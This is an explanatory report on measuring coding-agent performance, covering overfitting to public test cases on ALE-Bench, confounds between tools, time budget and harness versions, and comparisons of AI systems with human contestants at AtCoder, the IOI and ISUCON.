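On ALE-Bench, choosing the final program with fewer test cases seems to reduce performance only slightly. When Xu and colleagues chose the submission from finished searches using five public cases instead of 50, each search method's performance fell by between 10 and 35 points. Using five cases for the whole search also made little difference. The method with fresh starts and revisions scored 1,560 with five cases and 1,562 with 50, although three runs per method are too few to reliably detect differences under about 60 points.

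*Evolving Executable Pipeline Programs for AutoML with Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that repeatedly rewrote machine-learning programs. The median improvement was 3.21 points on the data used for selection and 2.95 on new data.

The overstatement can be far larger when there are few cases and each is scored only as right or wrong. Hu and Tang had small models rewrite their own instructions for classifying questions or solving maths problems, and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a fixed set of items. The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. In another test with 16 items, an existing optimiser called GEPA started from its own best instructions and appeared to gain a further 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

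Agents lose more from their choice of final submission on MLE-bench, a benchmark based on machine-learning contests. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which choosing the final submission by its test score, instead of the agent's validation score, raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. Part of that gain is luck, because the submission with the best test score may just happen to suit the test data. Another part arises because agents calculate their own validation scores. A bug can inflate such a score, and a search for the highest score will then favour the program with the bug. ALE-Bench avoids this problem by calculating the public scores itself.

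Sometimes careful selection makes no visible difference. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), agents trained a model and chose which version of it to submit. Claude Opus 5.5 set aside 56 tasks, tested versions on them in six rounds, and submitted the version from step 98 instead of the last one, from step 111. Claude Opus 5 submitted its last version and scored about as well.

### Revising on the same cases

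The formulas assume that the agent writes all its programs before seeing any public scores. In a revision loop, each program builds on the winners of earlier rounds, so small lucky gains can accumulate. For example, an agent might make 50 changes that each gain 0.1% on the public maps, with half of each gain due to chance.

In theory, repeated revision can be much worse than choosing once from a fixed list. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the usual statistical guarantees become uninformative once there are as many rounds of revision as cases. ALE-Agent had 1,000 programs and only 50 cases.

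Actual contests have done much better than the worst case. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) cites a review of more than 100 competitions on the data-science site Kaggle that found little severe overfitting. It also cites Blum and Hardt's explanation that a leaderboard only has to track the best result so far, which requires much less information than an accurate score for every entry. This is only partly reassuring for ALE-Bench, because the agent can see its score on every public case and so has more information to fit its program to.

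Hu and Tang found that the overstatement grew over the first few rounds and then levelled off. One possible reason is that a lucky winner becomes hard to beat, since later candidates must exceed its inflated score. That would slow the growth of the overstatement, but it might also make the loop reject real improvements. Hu and Tang couldn't tell from their experiments whether the loop did so.

### Programs that pass by mistake

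On pass/fail problems, an agent may write new programs until one passes its tests. The tests are imperfect, so the program that passes may still be wrong.

Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 30% chance of being right and a 10% chance of being wrong but passing the tests anyway. The first program to pass will be right with probability 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 75%. More attempts make it more likely that some program passes, but they can't raise the 75%. A stronger model that is right 80% of the time on its first attempt will do better, however many attempts the weaker model makes.

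Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this limit on two sets of short programming exercises. They accepted programs that passed each set's original tests, then checked their correctness with a much larger set of tests. Weaker models more often wrote wrong programs that passed the original tests, and several could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the same arithmetic applies to any model.

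When wrong answers are penalised, extra attempts can lower the overall result. Easy problems tend to pass early, so later attempts go mostly to hard ones, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if the attempts were free. Tests that reject a correct program do less harm, because the agent can usually try again. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that software tests can both pass wrong programs and reject correct ones.

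### Rescoring the finalists

An agent with an input generator can correct most of the overstatement by testing its best programs on maps it did not use in the search. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) notes that collecting new data for each such check was long the only known safe method. Collecting new data is expensive in most fields, but generating new maps for ahc006 takes only processor time.

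Suppose the agent takes the ten programs with the best public scores and runs each on the same 300 new maps. At about a minute per program, this takes ten minutes, whereas running all 1,000 programs on those maps would take more than 16 hours. The agent then submits the program with the best new score. Choosing again introduces a new overstatement, but it is at most about

m(10) × 5%/√300 = 1.54 × 0.29% = 0.44%,

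compared with 2.3% for the best of 1,000 on the public maps. A further set of maps for the winner alone would remove the rest on average, although it wouldn't change which program the agent submits.

Hu and Tang tested a related check on their instruction-writing loops. Scoring the first and current instructions on 64 new items removed the average error in the reported gain and reduced the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. A different rule, which used half of a fixed set of items to choose a rewrite and the other half to confirm it, did not improve the final instructions. It left fewer items for choosing the rewrite, a drawback that an agent with an input generator can largely avoid.

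The benefit for an ALE-Bench score is probably modest when the agent has 50 public cases. When it has only five, better selection might recover something like the 10 to 35 points that Xu and colleagues measured. Rescoring may be more useful for catching timeouts like those that gave Gemini 2.5 Pro scores of zero in its four-hour runs.

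## Telling a tool's effect from that of time, harness and model

An agent that rescores its best programs on 300 new maps needs an input generator. To measure how much the generator adds to the agent's score, a researcher has to run the same agent without it. Few published comparisons change only the tool. The agent with more tools often also has a bigger budget, a different harness or a different prompt, and each of these can raise a score by itself.

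### The comparison that measures a tool gain

To measure the gain from a tool, runs with and without it must use the same model, model settings, tasks, harness version, prompt and budget.

The prompts can't be identical, because the harness has to tell the model that the tool exists. A description of how to call the visualiser is part of the tool, but advice to keep improving the program isn't, so that advice should appear in both prompts or in neither.

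The researcher has to decide whether to give agents with and without the tool the same time budget or the same number of revisions. Suppose an agent on ahc006, the food-delivery problem, requests 30 drawings from a visualiser and spends two minutes on each. If both groups have four hours, this agent has only three left for revising its program, and the tool gain reflects the lost hour. If both groups get 100 revisions, the agent with the visualiser works an hour longer, and the tool gain doesn't account for the extra time. The gain measured with equal time is more useful to someone deciding whether to switch the tool on. It can easily be negative, even for a tool that gives correct and relevant information.

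### Offering a tool and using it

Even when a tool is switched on, the agent may never call it. Comparing finished runs that used the tool with those that didn't gives a misleading estimate of the effect of using it, because agents don't choose at random when to use a tool.

Suppose an agent attempts 50 easy and 50 hard tasks. Without a tool, it solves 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, 50 in all. Using the tool raises its chance of solving any task by 10 percentage points, but the agent mostly calls the tool when it is stuck.

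| Runs | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the tool | 9 of 10 | 12 of 40 | 21 of 50 (42%) |
| Did not use it | 32 of 40 | 2 of 10 | 34 of 50 (68%) |

Runs in which the agent used the tool scored 26 points lower than runs in which it didn't, although the tool helped every time it was used. Switching the tool off for comparison correctly shows a benefit, since the agent solves 55 tasks when it has the tool and 50 when it doesn't. The agent used the tool in half of the runs where it was available, so a 5-point gain from offering the tool corresponds to a 10-point gain from using it.

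The same pattern appears in real runs, where agents ran test files more often and made more tool calls on tasks they failed. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 7.2 tool calls on software tasks that an agent solved and 12.95 on tasks it failed. The failed tasks also took 2.7 times as many tokens.

Dividing the effect of offering a tool by the share of runs that used it gives the effect of using the tool only if the offer doesn't change the other runs, which may not be true. *Beacon* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on questions about images, with five runs in which the models could use tools and five in which the prompt banned them. It then selected the questions that a model had answered correctly under the ban and later answered without tools when it was free to use them. When tools were allowed, CodeV answered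 71% of these questions correctly, and the paper's own model, also called Beacon, 91%. Some of the drop is luck, because the selection required a correct answer under the ban, but the difference in prompt wording may also have contributed.

Their results also show that the change in accuracy from offering a model tools is a poor guide to how often it uses them. DeepEyesV2 used tools on more than 99% of both the easy and the hard questions, and its accuracy was 0.8 points higher with tools available. Thyme used them on about 7% of the easy questions and 4% of the hard ones, and gained 0.7 points.

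Wang and colleagues report "Tool-Gain", which is the share of all responses that used a tool and correctly answered a hard question, not a difference between two scores. They count a question as hard if the model got it right at most once in five attempts without tools. DeepEyesV2's Tool-Gain was 7.9%, while 6.1% of its responses used a tool and got an easy question wrong. They conclude that in existing models the harm on easy questions largely cancels the help on hard ones. The small differences in accuracy are better evidence for this than these two shares, because a model would sometimes get a hard question right, or an easy one wrong, without any tool.

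### A two-by-two example

Time and tools often change together, so it helps to vary them separately. The scores in this example are invented.

| | Short budget | Long budget | Effect of the longer budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without tools | 40 | 48 | +8 |
| With tools | 46 | 62 | +16 |
| Tool gain | +6 | +14 | |

A researcher who compares an old agent with no tools and a short budget to a new one with tools and a long budget will find a difference of 22 points. That is not the tool gain, which is 6 points on the short budget and 14 on the long one. The difference between those two gains is called the interaction:

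(62 − 48) − (46 − 40) = 8.

Of the 22 points, 6 come from the tools on a short budget, 8 come from the extra time without tools, and 8 appear only when the agent has both. Those last 8 can't be attributed from the data to either the tools or the time, so the clearest report gives all four scores, with and without tools on each budget.

An interaction like this is plausible for a visualiser. An agent with a short budget may see that its route doubles back but have no time left to rewrite the search. The interaction could also be negative, if an agent with a long budget eventually finds the same fault by trial and error. With only the scores of 40 and 62, a researcher couldn't tell these cases apart. The tools might have added nothing, with all 22 points coming from the extra time.

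On ALE-Bench, some of an interaction can come from the scale, because performance depends on rank.

### The OpenHands trial

Imajuku and colleagues gave agents a visualiser in only one experiment, and its results are hard to interpret because several things changed at once. They ran three models on all 40 ALE-Bench problems in OpenHands, which gives an agent a command line, a file editor and a web browser. The agent could search the web for algorithms, but not for the contest itself, and had up to four hours per problem.

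| Model | Performance in OpenHands | Compared with one-shot | Compared with the revision loop | Cost per problem | Responses per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 625 | −144 | −592 | $0.11 | about 23 |
| o4-mini-high | 918 | +77 | −602 | $2.32 | about 44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 909 | +77 | −443 | $3.33 | about 22 |

All three agents scored far lower than in the four-hour revision loop, where they had no command line, browser or visualiser. GPT-4.1 mini even scored lower than in the one-shot setting. Taken at face value, these results mean that the extra tools lowered the agents' scores by between 443 and 602 points.

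But the two harnesses also had different stopping rules. The loop kept requesting new versions until time ran out, and drew between about 80 and 210 responses per problem. In OpenHands the agent could stop at any time, and it often did so well before the limit. It was told in the opening prompt to keep refining its program even after the judge accepted it, but after each evaluation it was invited to finish if it thought it had done its best. The agent may also have spent many of its responses running commands or editing files, whereas a response in the loop normally contained a complete new program.

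The loop also submitted its best-scoring version, whereas the graders in OpenHands took whatever was in the solution file when the agent stopped, even if an earlier version had been better. o4-mini-high performed below 400 on 15% of the problems in OpenHands, 7.5% in the one-shot setting and none in the loop. Leaving a poor version in the file would cause such failures, but so could stopping early. OpenHands also used its own model settings, which may have differed from the loop's.

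The visualiser was awkward to use. After a program passed the public evaluation, the harness sent the agent the address of a local web page, along with the input and output of the first public case. To see a drawing, the agent had to open the page in its browser, work out the identifiers of the two text fields, paste in the input and output, and look further down the page. On ahc006 the input alone contains 4,000 coordinates. Unless the agent automated the pasting, it had to write them all out again, and a single wrong digit would have changed the map. The drawing showed only the first public case, which was not necessarily one where the program did badly.

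The agents may never have seen a drawing. Imajuku and colleagues write that they did not use the models' image input in their experiments. If that includes the OpenHands trial, the browser could have given the model no more than the page's text. They also don't report how often the agents opened the browser.

The trial therefore measures how well three models did, in a single run each, in one version of OpenHands with one set of prompts. Imajuku and colleagues list the visualiser among the tools they had not tested enough. To measure how much it helped, they would have needed to run OpenHands with and without it, under the same rules for stopping and for choosing the final program.

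### One harness, 35 releases

Developers change harnesses so often that naming one is not enough to hold it constant. Ben Sghaier and colleagues counted an average of ten releases a week for Qwen Code, Alibaba's command-line coding agent. Many such agents update themselves, so a researcher who runs one without a tool one week and with the tool the next may be comparing two versions of the harness.

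Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested 35 successive releases of the Qwen Code harness with the same model, which they ran on their own server so that no provider could change it. They ran each release twice on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of ten minutes per attempt. The releases solved between 23% and 39% of tasks, with no significant trend from older to newer.

Some of that 16-point range is chance. When the same release was run twice on the same task, the two runs had the same outcome, solved or unsolved, 87.7% of the time. At that level of disagreement, chance alone gives each release's solve rate a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, and the best and worst of 35 identical releases would typically differ by about 10 points. The agreement between runs limits how much of the range chance can explain, but it does not rule chance out, although Ben Sghaier and colleagues argue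 that it does. Some releases were probably better than others, but by less than 16 points.

The rise in token use is much clearer, from an average of about 391,000 tokens per task in the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest nine. The opening prompt grew by about 8%, and the agent took about 18% more turns. Because the harness sends the whole conversation back to the model on every turn, token use grows faster than the number of turns. A limit of 500,000 tokens would let an early release finish an average task but stop a late release before it finished, and a tool tested in the late release could look worse for that reason.

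The changes behind such shifts can be easy to miss. One release rewrote the code-search tools and changed how the harness presented tool output to the model. The agent used at least 50% more tokens and solved the same share of tasks, 26%. Another release included a five-line edit to the default sampling settings, so a researcher who installed it and kept the same named model would still have changed how the model behaved.

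These results come from one harness and one fairly small model, so other combinations may be more or less sensitive. They are still a good reason to keep the exact release fixed and to run both conditions during the same period.

### Pairing and repeated runs

A single run with a tool and a single run without it will differ even if the tool does nothing. The best protection against this is to use the same tasks in both conditions and analyse the difference on each task, as Chen, Peng and colleagues did when they changed the instructions about writing tests. This removes differences in difficulty between tasks, which are usually much larger than a tool's effect.

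On pass/fail tasks, a paired test uses only the tasks whose result changed. Suppose an agent solves 250 of 500 tasks without a tool and 262 with it, because it gained 20 tasks and lost 8. If the tool made no difference, each of those 28 tasks would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 would occur about 4% of the time. An unpaired test would compare only the totals, 250 and 262, and would show no significant difference.

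For scores, let n be the number of problems and r the number of runs per problem in each condition. Let σ be the standard deviation between repeated runs on the same problem, and τ the standard deviation of the tool's true effect from one problem to another. The standard error of the average gain is then

√((τ² + 2σ²/r) / n).

No one has published values of σ and τ for a tool on ALE-Bench. With invented but plausible ones, σ = 200 and τ = 150 points of performance, and a standard deviation of 500 between problems, the approximate 95% margins are:

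| Design | Margin around the measured gain |
|---|---|
| Different problems in each condition, 40 each, one run | ±240 |
| The same 40 problems, one run | ±99 |
| The same 40 problems, three runs | ±69 |
| The same 40 problems, ten runs | ±54 |

More runs reduce only the error from σ. Reducing the error from τ requires more problems, and ALE-Bench has just 40. On the ten problems of the lite version, three runs would leave a margin of nearly 140 points, so an experiment there could easily fail to detect a useful tool's effect.

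Repeated runs are affordable for some models. One pass of o4-mini-high through all 40 problems in the revision loop cost about $287. A two-by-two experiment with three runs of each combination takes 12 passes, so it would cost at most about $3,400, and less if the short budget were much shorter than the long one.

### Gains that differ between models

Even a precisely measured gain on one model may not hold for another. Gao and colleagues' image-reading tool, for instance, raised Gemini 3.7 Flash's scores and lowered Kimi K3's. *OpenVisTool* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader comparison. Its benchmark, OpenVisTool-Bench, has 559 tasks of five kinds: reading charts, reading tables, finding small targets on a computer screen, searching large images for details, and writing the code for a web page from pictures of it. The tools can crop, enhance and mark images, and display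 a web page from its code. Each score below is the average of four runs.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain | Gain on web pages alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.9 | 49.0 | +7.1 | +2.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 38.8 | 43.8 | +5.0 | −2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.3 | 32.1 | −1.2 | +1.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 33.1 | 47.6 | +14.5 | +4.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.8 | 33.9 | +3.1 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 24.0 | 23.3 | −0.7 | +1.6 |

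Kimi K2.6 scored 5.7 points below Qwen3.5-27B without tools and 3.8 points above it with them, so a ranking made in one condition doesn't predict the ranking in the other. A benchmark that always supplies tools can't show whether a model leads because it sees better or because it uses the tools better.

The average gain also depends on the mix of tasks. Kimi K2.6 gained 36 points on image search, which accounts for half of its average gain. The web-page tasks are the closest to using a coding visualiser, because the model can display what its own code produces and compare it with the target. Gains on these tasks were much smaller, and Qwen3.5-27B did slightly worse with the tools.

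Xiang and colleagues also trained several of these models on examples of good tool use. For Qwen3.5-9B, they report an improvement of 12.5 points, from 33.3 before training to 45.8 after it. But the model had tools only for the second score, so the improvement combines the effects of training and tools. The untrained model scored 32.1 with tools, but the main results omit the trained model's score without them. That score might well have been above 33.3, since training raised the same model's score without tools from 61.2 to 66.9 on the full set of ChartMuseum questions.

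### Tasks chosen because tools help

The gains on OpenVisTool-Bench also depend on how Xiang and colleagues selected its chart and table questions. They had three models answer each candidate question five times with tools and five times without. They kept a question if tools raised at least one model's success rate by at least 0.4, or two more correct answers out of five. Only 110 of 2,162 chart questions and 126 of 5,522 table questions passed.

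Some questions will pass a rule like this by chance. Suppose the tools are useless and a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, with or without them. About 17% of the time, it will answer correctly at least two more times with tools than without. With three such models, the chance that at least one does so is 43% if their results are independent. Xiang and colleagues also describe the threshold as "more than" 0.4, which would lower that chance to about 16%. Under the looser threshold, if all three models had a 50% chance on about one chart question in eight, 110 questions could pass even with useless tools.

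This kind of luck disappears when researchers rerun the selected questions, so it shouldn't inflate the published scores, which come from new runs and mostly from other models. But it would badly inflate a gain calculated from the selection runs.

A second effect remains however often the runs are repeated. The rule keeps questions on which tools really do help and drops those on which they make no difference or do harm. The gain on the remaining questions is real, but it applies only to questions of that kind. Kimi K2.6 gained 13.4 points on the 110 chart questions. If tools made no difference to it on the other 2,052, its gain on the whole set would be

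13.4 × 110 / 2,162 ≈ 0.7 points.

The true figure could be higher, because the rule also drops questions with small gains, or below zero, if tools do harm on many of the others. Xiang and colleagues tested some of their models on the complete chart and table sets, but with tools switched off, so those results don't show whether the true figure is higher or lower.

They chose the other three kinds of task because such tasks seemed to need tools, but did not filter them by tool gain. Of the 1,581 computer-screen examples, they took the 117 with the smallest targets. This is a reasonable way to test how well models use tools, which was their purpose, but it can't show how much the tools would add to ordinary work. A subset of ALE-Bench containing only problems where a visualiser had already raised scores would have the same limitation.

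## Comparing agents with human contestants

ALE-Bench's performance scale compares a program with the people who entered the original contest. Human entrants average about 1,260, so a model that averages 1,520 appears to be a better algorithm engineer than most of them, though this depends on the resources the model and the entrants each had.

### Why agents get the contestants' tools

Human contest scores reflect testing, plotting and revision. AtCoder entrants run their programs on generated inputs, look at the output in the visualiser and keep submitting better versions. An agent that had to submit its first draft would be compared with people who had revised theirs many times. Imajuku and colleagues therefore gave agents the same kinds of tools, so that a session would resemble taking part in the contest.

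*How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) makes a less even comparison, using problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a yearly contest for school students. An IOI problem is worth 100 points, divided among subtasks, and contestants keep their best result on each subtask across all their submissions. If one program solves only subtasks worth a total of 40 points and another solves only the rest, a contestant who submits both gets all 100. The AI could make just one submission, so it would have scored at most 60 with either program.

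Results in Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues' *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) suggest how much allowing several submissions per problem can matter. One of their models, Nemotron-3-Nano-CC, averaged 291 out of 600 on IOI 2025 with one program per problem. When it wrote 200 programs per problem and kept the best result on each subtask, it averaged 461, above the gold-medal threshold of 438.3. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem, so 461 overstates how well the model compares with them, while 291 greatly understates it.

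### What the same tools leave unequal

The biggest difference is the number of trials. Sakana AI estimates that a person revises a program at most a dozen times in a four-hour contest, while a model can make about 100 revisions and ALE-Agent generates hundreds or thousands of programs. In the ALE-Bench experiments, o4-mini-high scored an average of 841 with up to five attempts and 1,520 with more than a hundred. The human average lies between those scores, so whether the model beats an average entrant depends on how many attempts it gets.

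Some contests penalise wrong submissions. The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) ranks teams by problems solved and breaks ties by time, adding 20 minutes for each wrong submission on a problem that the team eventually solves. Ficek and colleagues' system submits programs in batches of ten, so nine wrong programs in a batch would add three hours to its time. They report that it solved nine of the 12 problems from the 2025 finals, as many as the lowest-ranked gold-medal team, but this comparison leaves out the time penalty.

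ALE-Bench's rules also allow an agent unlimited computing power while it develops its program. They forbid human help only after the agent has received the problem. ALE-Agent, for example, comes with hints about simulated annealing from people who know these contests well. Human contestants also prepare, and may bring years of practice and a personal library of code.

Other differences favour people. AtCoder's entrants can see each other's scores during the contest, and some can guess from a score what method produced it. Others who have fine-tuned a program and still see rivals far ahead at least know that a better method exists. ALE-Bench leaves out the live leaderboard because AtCoder treats the data as confidential, and Imajuku and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the agents' task slightly harder. Their experiments also gave agents the problem statements without the pictures. In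 short contests, people could also resubmit after seeing the scores that decided their rank.

Models could also have an advantage on old problems, because their training data may include the solutions. Imajuku and colleagues found no notable change in performance around the models' training cutoff dates. A contest organiser also reviewed all 12 programs that had reached a performance of 2,000 in the revision runs and found none that closely resembled a human entry. A live contest largely removes this concern, since the problem is new to everyone.

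### Why ratings mislead

AtCoder's long-term ratings also distort the comparison. In the four-hour revision runs, o4-mini-high's rating of 2,104 put it in the top 11.8% of active users, but its average performance put it in the top 22.3%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 15.7% and 36.8%.

Imajuku and colleagues compared o4-mini-high with people of similar rating.

| Share of contests with a performance of | o4-mini-high | People rated 2,050–2,150 |
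|---|---|---|
| 2,400 or more | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| 1,600 or more | 32.5% | 56.2% |

The model had slightly more outstanding results than these people but far fewer good ones. Its 32.5% is close to the 33.9% for people rated between 1,600 and 1,700.

AtCoder designed the rating for people, who can choose which contests to enter. It rewards high results and barely penalises low ones, so that people have no reason to skip a contest they might do badly in. For example, suppose a simplified rating averaged a contestant's best ten results out of 40. Someone who performed at 1,520 every time would be rated 1,520. Someone who reached 2,300 in ten contests and 1,260 in the other 30 would also average 1,520 across all 40, but would be rated 2,300.

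An agent's rating also depends partly on how many problems its developers ran it on. When Imajuku and colleagues recalculated o4-mini-high's results for only the ten lite problems, its average performance fell from 1,520 to 1,411 and its rating from 2,104 to 1,386. On ten problems, the rating put the model in the top 48.2% and the average put it in the top 31.2%, so here the rating made it look worse than the average did. Part of the rating's fall comes from losing the model's best results, since it never reached 2,000 on the lite problems. The rest is probably because AtCoder's ratings start low and rise as a contestant enters more contests.

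### Live AtCoder contests

AI systems have also entered contests while people were competing, and their results improved quickly.

| Contest | System | Place | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHC 046, 2025 | ALE-Agent | 154th | Four hours, about 1,000 people |
| AHC 047, May 2025 | ALE-Agent | 21st | Four hours, about 1,000 people |
| World Tour Finals 2025, heuristic | OpenAI | 2nd | Ten hours, 12 human finalists |
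| AHC 058, December 2025 | ALE-Agent | 1st | Four hours, 804 people |
| World Tour Finals 2026, heuristic | OpenAI | 1st | Two days, a problem meant to favour people |
| World Tour Finals 2026, algorithmic | OpenAI | 1st | Seven hours, 12 human finalists, no internet for the AI |

ALE-Agent took part with AtCoder's permission. Its first two contests were only weeks apart, so its rise from 154th to 21st may be due more to differences between the problems than to changes in the agent. During AHC 047, it rose from 82nd to 21st as it added more kinds of moves to its annealing program and made them faster.

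For AHC 058, a production-planning contest, Sakana AI reports 4,773 model calls, or one every three seconds, and a total cost of about $1,300. The agent made its first submission after two hours and immediately took the lead. The eventual runner-up then caught up, but the agent regained first place about two and a half hours into the contest and kept it until the end.

Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected it to be hard for language models because it seemed to require insight from experiments. After reading the agent's logs, he still thought that people reasoned more accurately about how to build a good first plan. He attributed the agent's advantage to an overwhelming number of trials combined with a model's reasoning. According to Yoichi Iwata, who oversees these contests at AtCoder, the agent also found moves that rebuild large parts of a plan at once, which went beyond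 the solution the setters had expected. The human runner-up used the same general idea.

The ALE-Agent that won differed from the early 2025 version, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro. It combined GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro and drew lessons from its own failed attempts. Sakana AI has not yet worked out which parts of the design contributed most. The agent's rating after the win corresponded to 66th place among active users, so it was still not reliably better than every person.

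OpenAI's system faced a much stronger field in the 2025 heuristic final. It worked for ten hours without help under the same rules as the finalists, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*. GovTech's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions* reports that the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, beat it by 1,812,272,558,909 points to 1,654,675,725,406, a margin of about 9.5%.

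A year later, AI beat the human contestants by a wide margin. In Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), Dębiak guesses that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the AI's score on the heuristic problem. In the algorithmic division, where programs must give exact answers, OpenAI's system solved all five problems, including two that no finalist solved. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that it scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best human.

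Borys Minaiev of OpenAI told viewers of the contest that the 2026 system was a model comparable to GPT-5.6, with a small harness for using more computing during the run. The Decoder's report gives no figure for how much computing it used. The system clearly produced better solutions than some of the best programmers in the world within the same time, but the reports don't include enough information to compare the resources used. OpenAI sponsored both finals.

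### The International Olympiad in Informatics

The IOI limits everyone to 50 submissions per problem. A person who writes 20 programs in five hours would hardly notice this limit, but OpenAI's o1-ioi system wrote 10,000 programs for each problem at IOI 2024 and had to choose 50. According to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a random choice would have scored 156 points on average, and the system's selection method added nearly 60. Without the limit, the system scored 362.14, enough for a gold medal.

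Ficek and colleagues designed GenCorrect, a five-round revision loop, around the same limit. In each round, the model writes up to 200 programs per problem. The harness groups similar programs and submits one from each of ten groups. The judge returns a score for each subtask, and the next round's prompt includes the best subtask scores so far and three earlier programs.

On IOI 2025, the loop raised Nemotron-3-Nano-CC's score from 291 points to 468. Not all of this gain came from feedback. The first round uses no feedback but still averaged 360.6 points, because it draws on many programs instead of one. The other four rounds added 107.6 points, but they also used up to 800 more programs and 40 more submissions per problem.

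The larger Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC scored 304 with a single program and 502 after five rounds of feedback. Without feedback, the best subtask results from 200 of its programs added up to 505. Feedback may therefore have helped mainly by reducing the number of submissions needed to reach about the same score, from 200 to 50.

For IOI 2026, Ficek and colleagues ran an adapted version of the larger model during the contest, before the problems were public. It had the same two five-hour sessions and submission limit as the contestants, and no internet access. It scored 535.4 out of 600, compared with 498.27 for the top contestant and a gold threshold of 361.12. The IOI did not supervise the run or include it in the official ranking.

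The system used up to 760 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. It wrote 1,800 programs per problem, with 200 in each of the first four rounds and 1,000 in the last. To choose among the last 1,000, the model wrote its own input generators and a scoring script, and the harness ran every program on 100 generated inputs. To get many more attempts, the researchers had also compressed the model so that it wrote 3.7 times as fast, although this lowered its score with a single program from 59.4% to 52.8% in tests on IOI 2025.

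Five later runs with the standard loop averaged 521.72 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The average score would have beaten the top contestant, but the lowest would have finished just behind. Ficek and colleagues call the result a comparison of systems, "rather than an equal-resource comparison with human contestants".

Deng and colleagues tested a weaker system on the same 2026 problems. Four rounds of revision with ARBITER, their fault-finding model, raised its expected score from 240.49 to 385.46. With the kind of feedback contestants get from the official judge instead, the score reached only 334.6 under the same submission limit. The system would have won gold only with ARBITER.

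### A contest where everyone may use agents

ISUCON, a Japanese contest, gives teams of up to three people eight hours to make a slow web service as fast as possible. The organisers placed no restrictions on AI in 2026. In *ISUCON2026 問題解説と講評*, whywaita (2026), one of the problem-setters, says they worried that the result could depend mainly on how much each team spent on coding agents. They discussed a ban, but decided that they couldn't enforce one and that the fastest service should win, however the team achieved it. They put important clues outside the source code, such as delays between servers in different regions, so that reading the code would not be enough.

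The winning entry ran for the full eight hours without human intervention, but laiso (2026) reports in *ISUCON2026をClaude Codeが優勝したらしい* that its developer, Yoshinori Kawasaki, had spent more than three months on the harness. He tested it on past contests and on problems he had written, and built a tool that used the score history and remaining time to determine when to stop. Kawasaki's slides, *ISUCON2026 マルチリージョン構成におけるデータのインメモリ化 #isucon_namalog*, explain a design from the agent's code that keeps matching copies of the data in memory across regions.

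Other teams prepared and supervised their agents differently. In *ISUCON2026 準優勝 参加記*, the runner-up, ichyo (2026), describes giving Claude Code a prompt written in advance, watching it work and occasionally asking questions, such as why a server was idle, which prompted further improvements. The team scored 475,546 points. In *ISUCON2026に参加して学生2位でした*, pirosiki (2026) recalls how a two-person student team prepared tools and notes for its agent and left the coding to it. The team scored 211,213 points and came 36th. Its tools supported the wrong database, but the agent fixed them during the contest.

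These teams had the same eight hours and official scoring program, yet the runner-up scored more than twice as much as the students. The accounts don't give enough detail to separate the effects of preparation, model, spending and human questions, but they show that a rule against human help during a run, like ALE-Bench's, doesn't account for a large human contribution.

### Whole systems or matched resources

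One view is that capability is whatever the whole system achieves. A delivery company that needs shorter routes cares about the finished program and its price, not how many drafts the agent threw away. Human contests don't equalise preparation or talent either. The top human score in AHC 058 was the best of 804 entries, which represent up to 3,216 hours of work, so in a sense the human field also produced many programs and kept the best one, as the agent did.

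The opposing view is that a fair contest must also match resources, because otherwise the result may mostly reflect spending. This is difficult because an hour of a person's work has no agreed equivalent in chips or model calls. The IOI run gave the agent the same hours as the contestants, but it used up to 760 chips. Matching money would require putting a price on a top contestant's time, and limiting an agent to the number of trials a person can make would take away the speed that makes it useful.

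The whole-system view is better for deciding whether AI can now do this work. By 2026, it could do so in contests lasting from a few hours to two days, often better than the best people. But these results are weak evidence that a model tests, diagnoses or chooses better than a person, because a system that writes 1,800 programs per problem could be worse at all three and still win. To show that a model is better at these skills, an agent would have to win with about as many revisions as a person makes, roughly a dozen, and no agent did so in these live contests.

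Dębiak's guess about the 2026 final suggests comparing agents with people by how much longer people would have to work to reach the agent's score. This avoids converting human effort into computing power. AtCoder lets people keep improving their programs after a contest ends, and Imajuku and colleagues note that these later programs often beat the contest's best score. Records of how long people spent on them could be used to measure the extra time instead of guessing it.

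## Designing the tools and the rules for their use

Whether an agent should get the same resources as a human contestant depends on what the comparison is for. Most other rules about tools also depend on this, including whether to supply an input generator, how much a test run should report and whose harness to use.

### Choosing what to measure

A benchmark's rules for tool use should depend on whether it aims to measure how well a model writes code unaided, how well a model uses a fixed set of tools, or the best result that any system can reach.

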